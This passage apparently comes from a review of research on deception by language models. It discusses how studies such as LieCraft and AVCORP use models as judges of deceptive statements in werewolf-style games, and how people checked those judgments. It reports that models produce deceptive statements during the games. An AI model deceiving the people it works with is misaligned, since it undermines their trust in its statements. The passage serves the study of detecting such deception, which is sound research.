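Many of these studies rely on models to judge other models. In LieCraft, GPT-4o sorted the deceptive statements of all twelve models, including its own. It classed no more than 9% of any model's deceptive statements as outright falsehoods. In AVCORP, Claude models chose between candidate dialogues and between candidate reasoning traces. Both teams had people check some of the judgments. Agreement was high in LieCraft's 100 cases, and AVCORP's two reviewers agreed with the judge on 96 and 97 of 100 pairs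 of traces. These checks support the judges' choices, but they can't show that the dialogue resembles human deception. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that their dialogue may lack the hesitations, changes of subject and emotional cues of real liars.

Studies that score votes or accusations don't need a judge to say who was the werewolf, because the game program assigned the roles. But knowing the roles isn't enough to label individual statements, since a werewolf says many true things and villagers make false claims. A detector for use outside the games would have to judge individual statements, and the labels for training it often come from another model.
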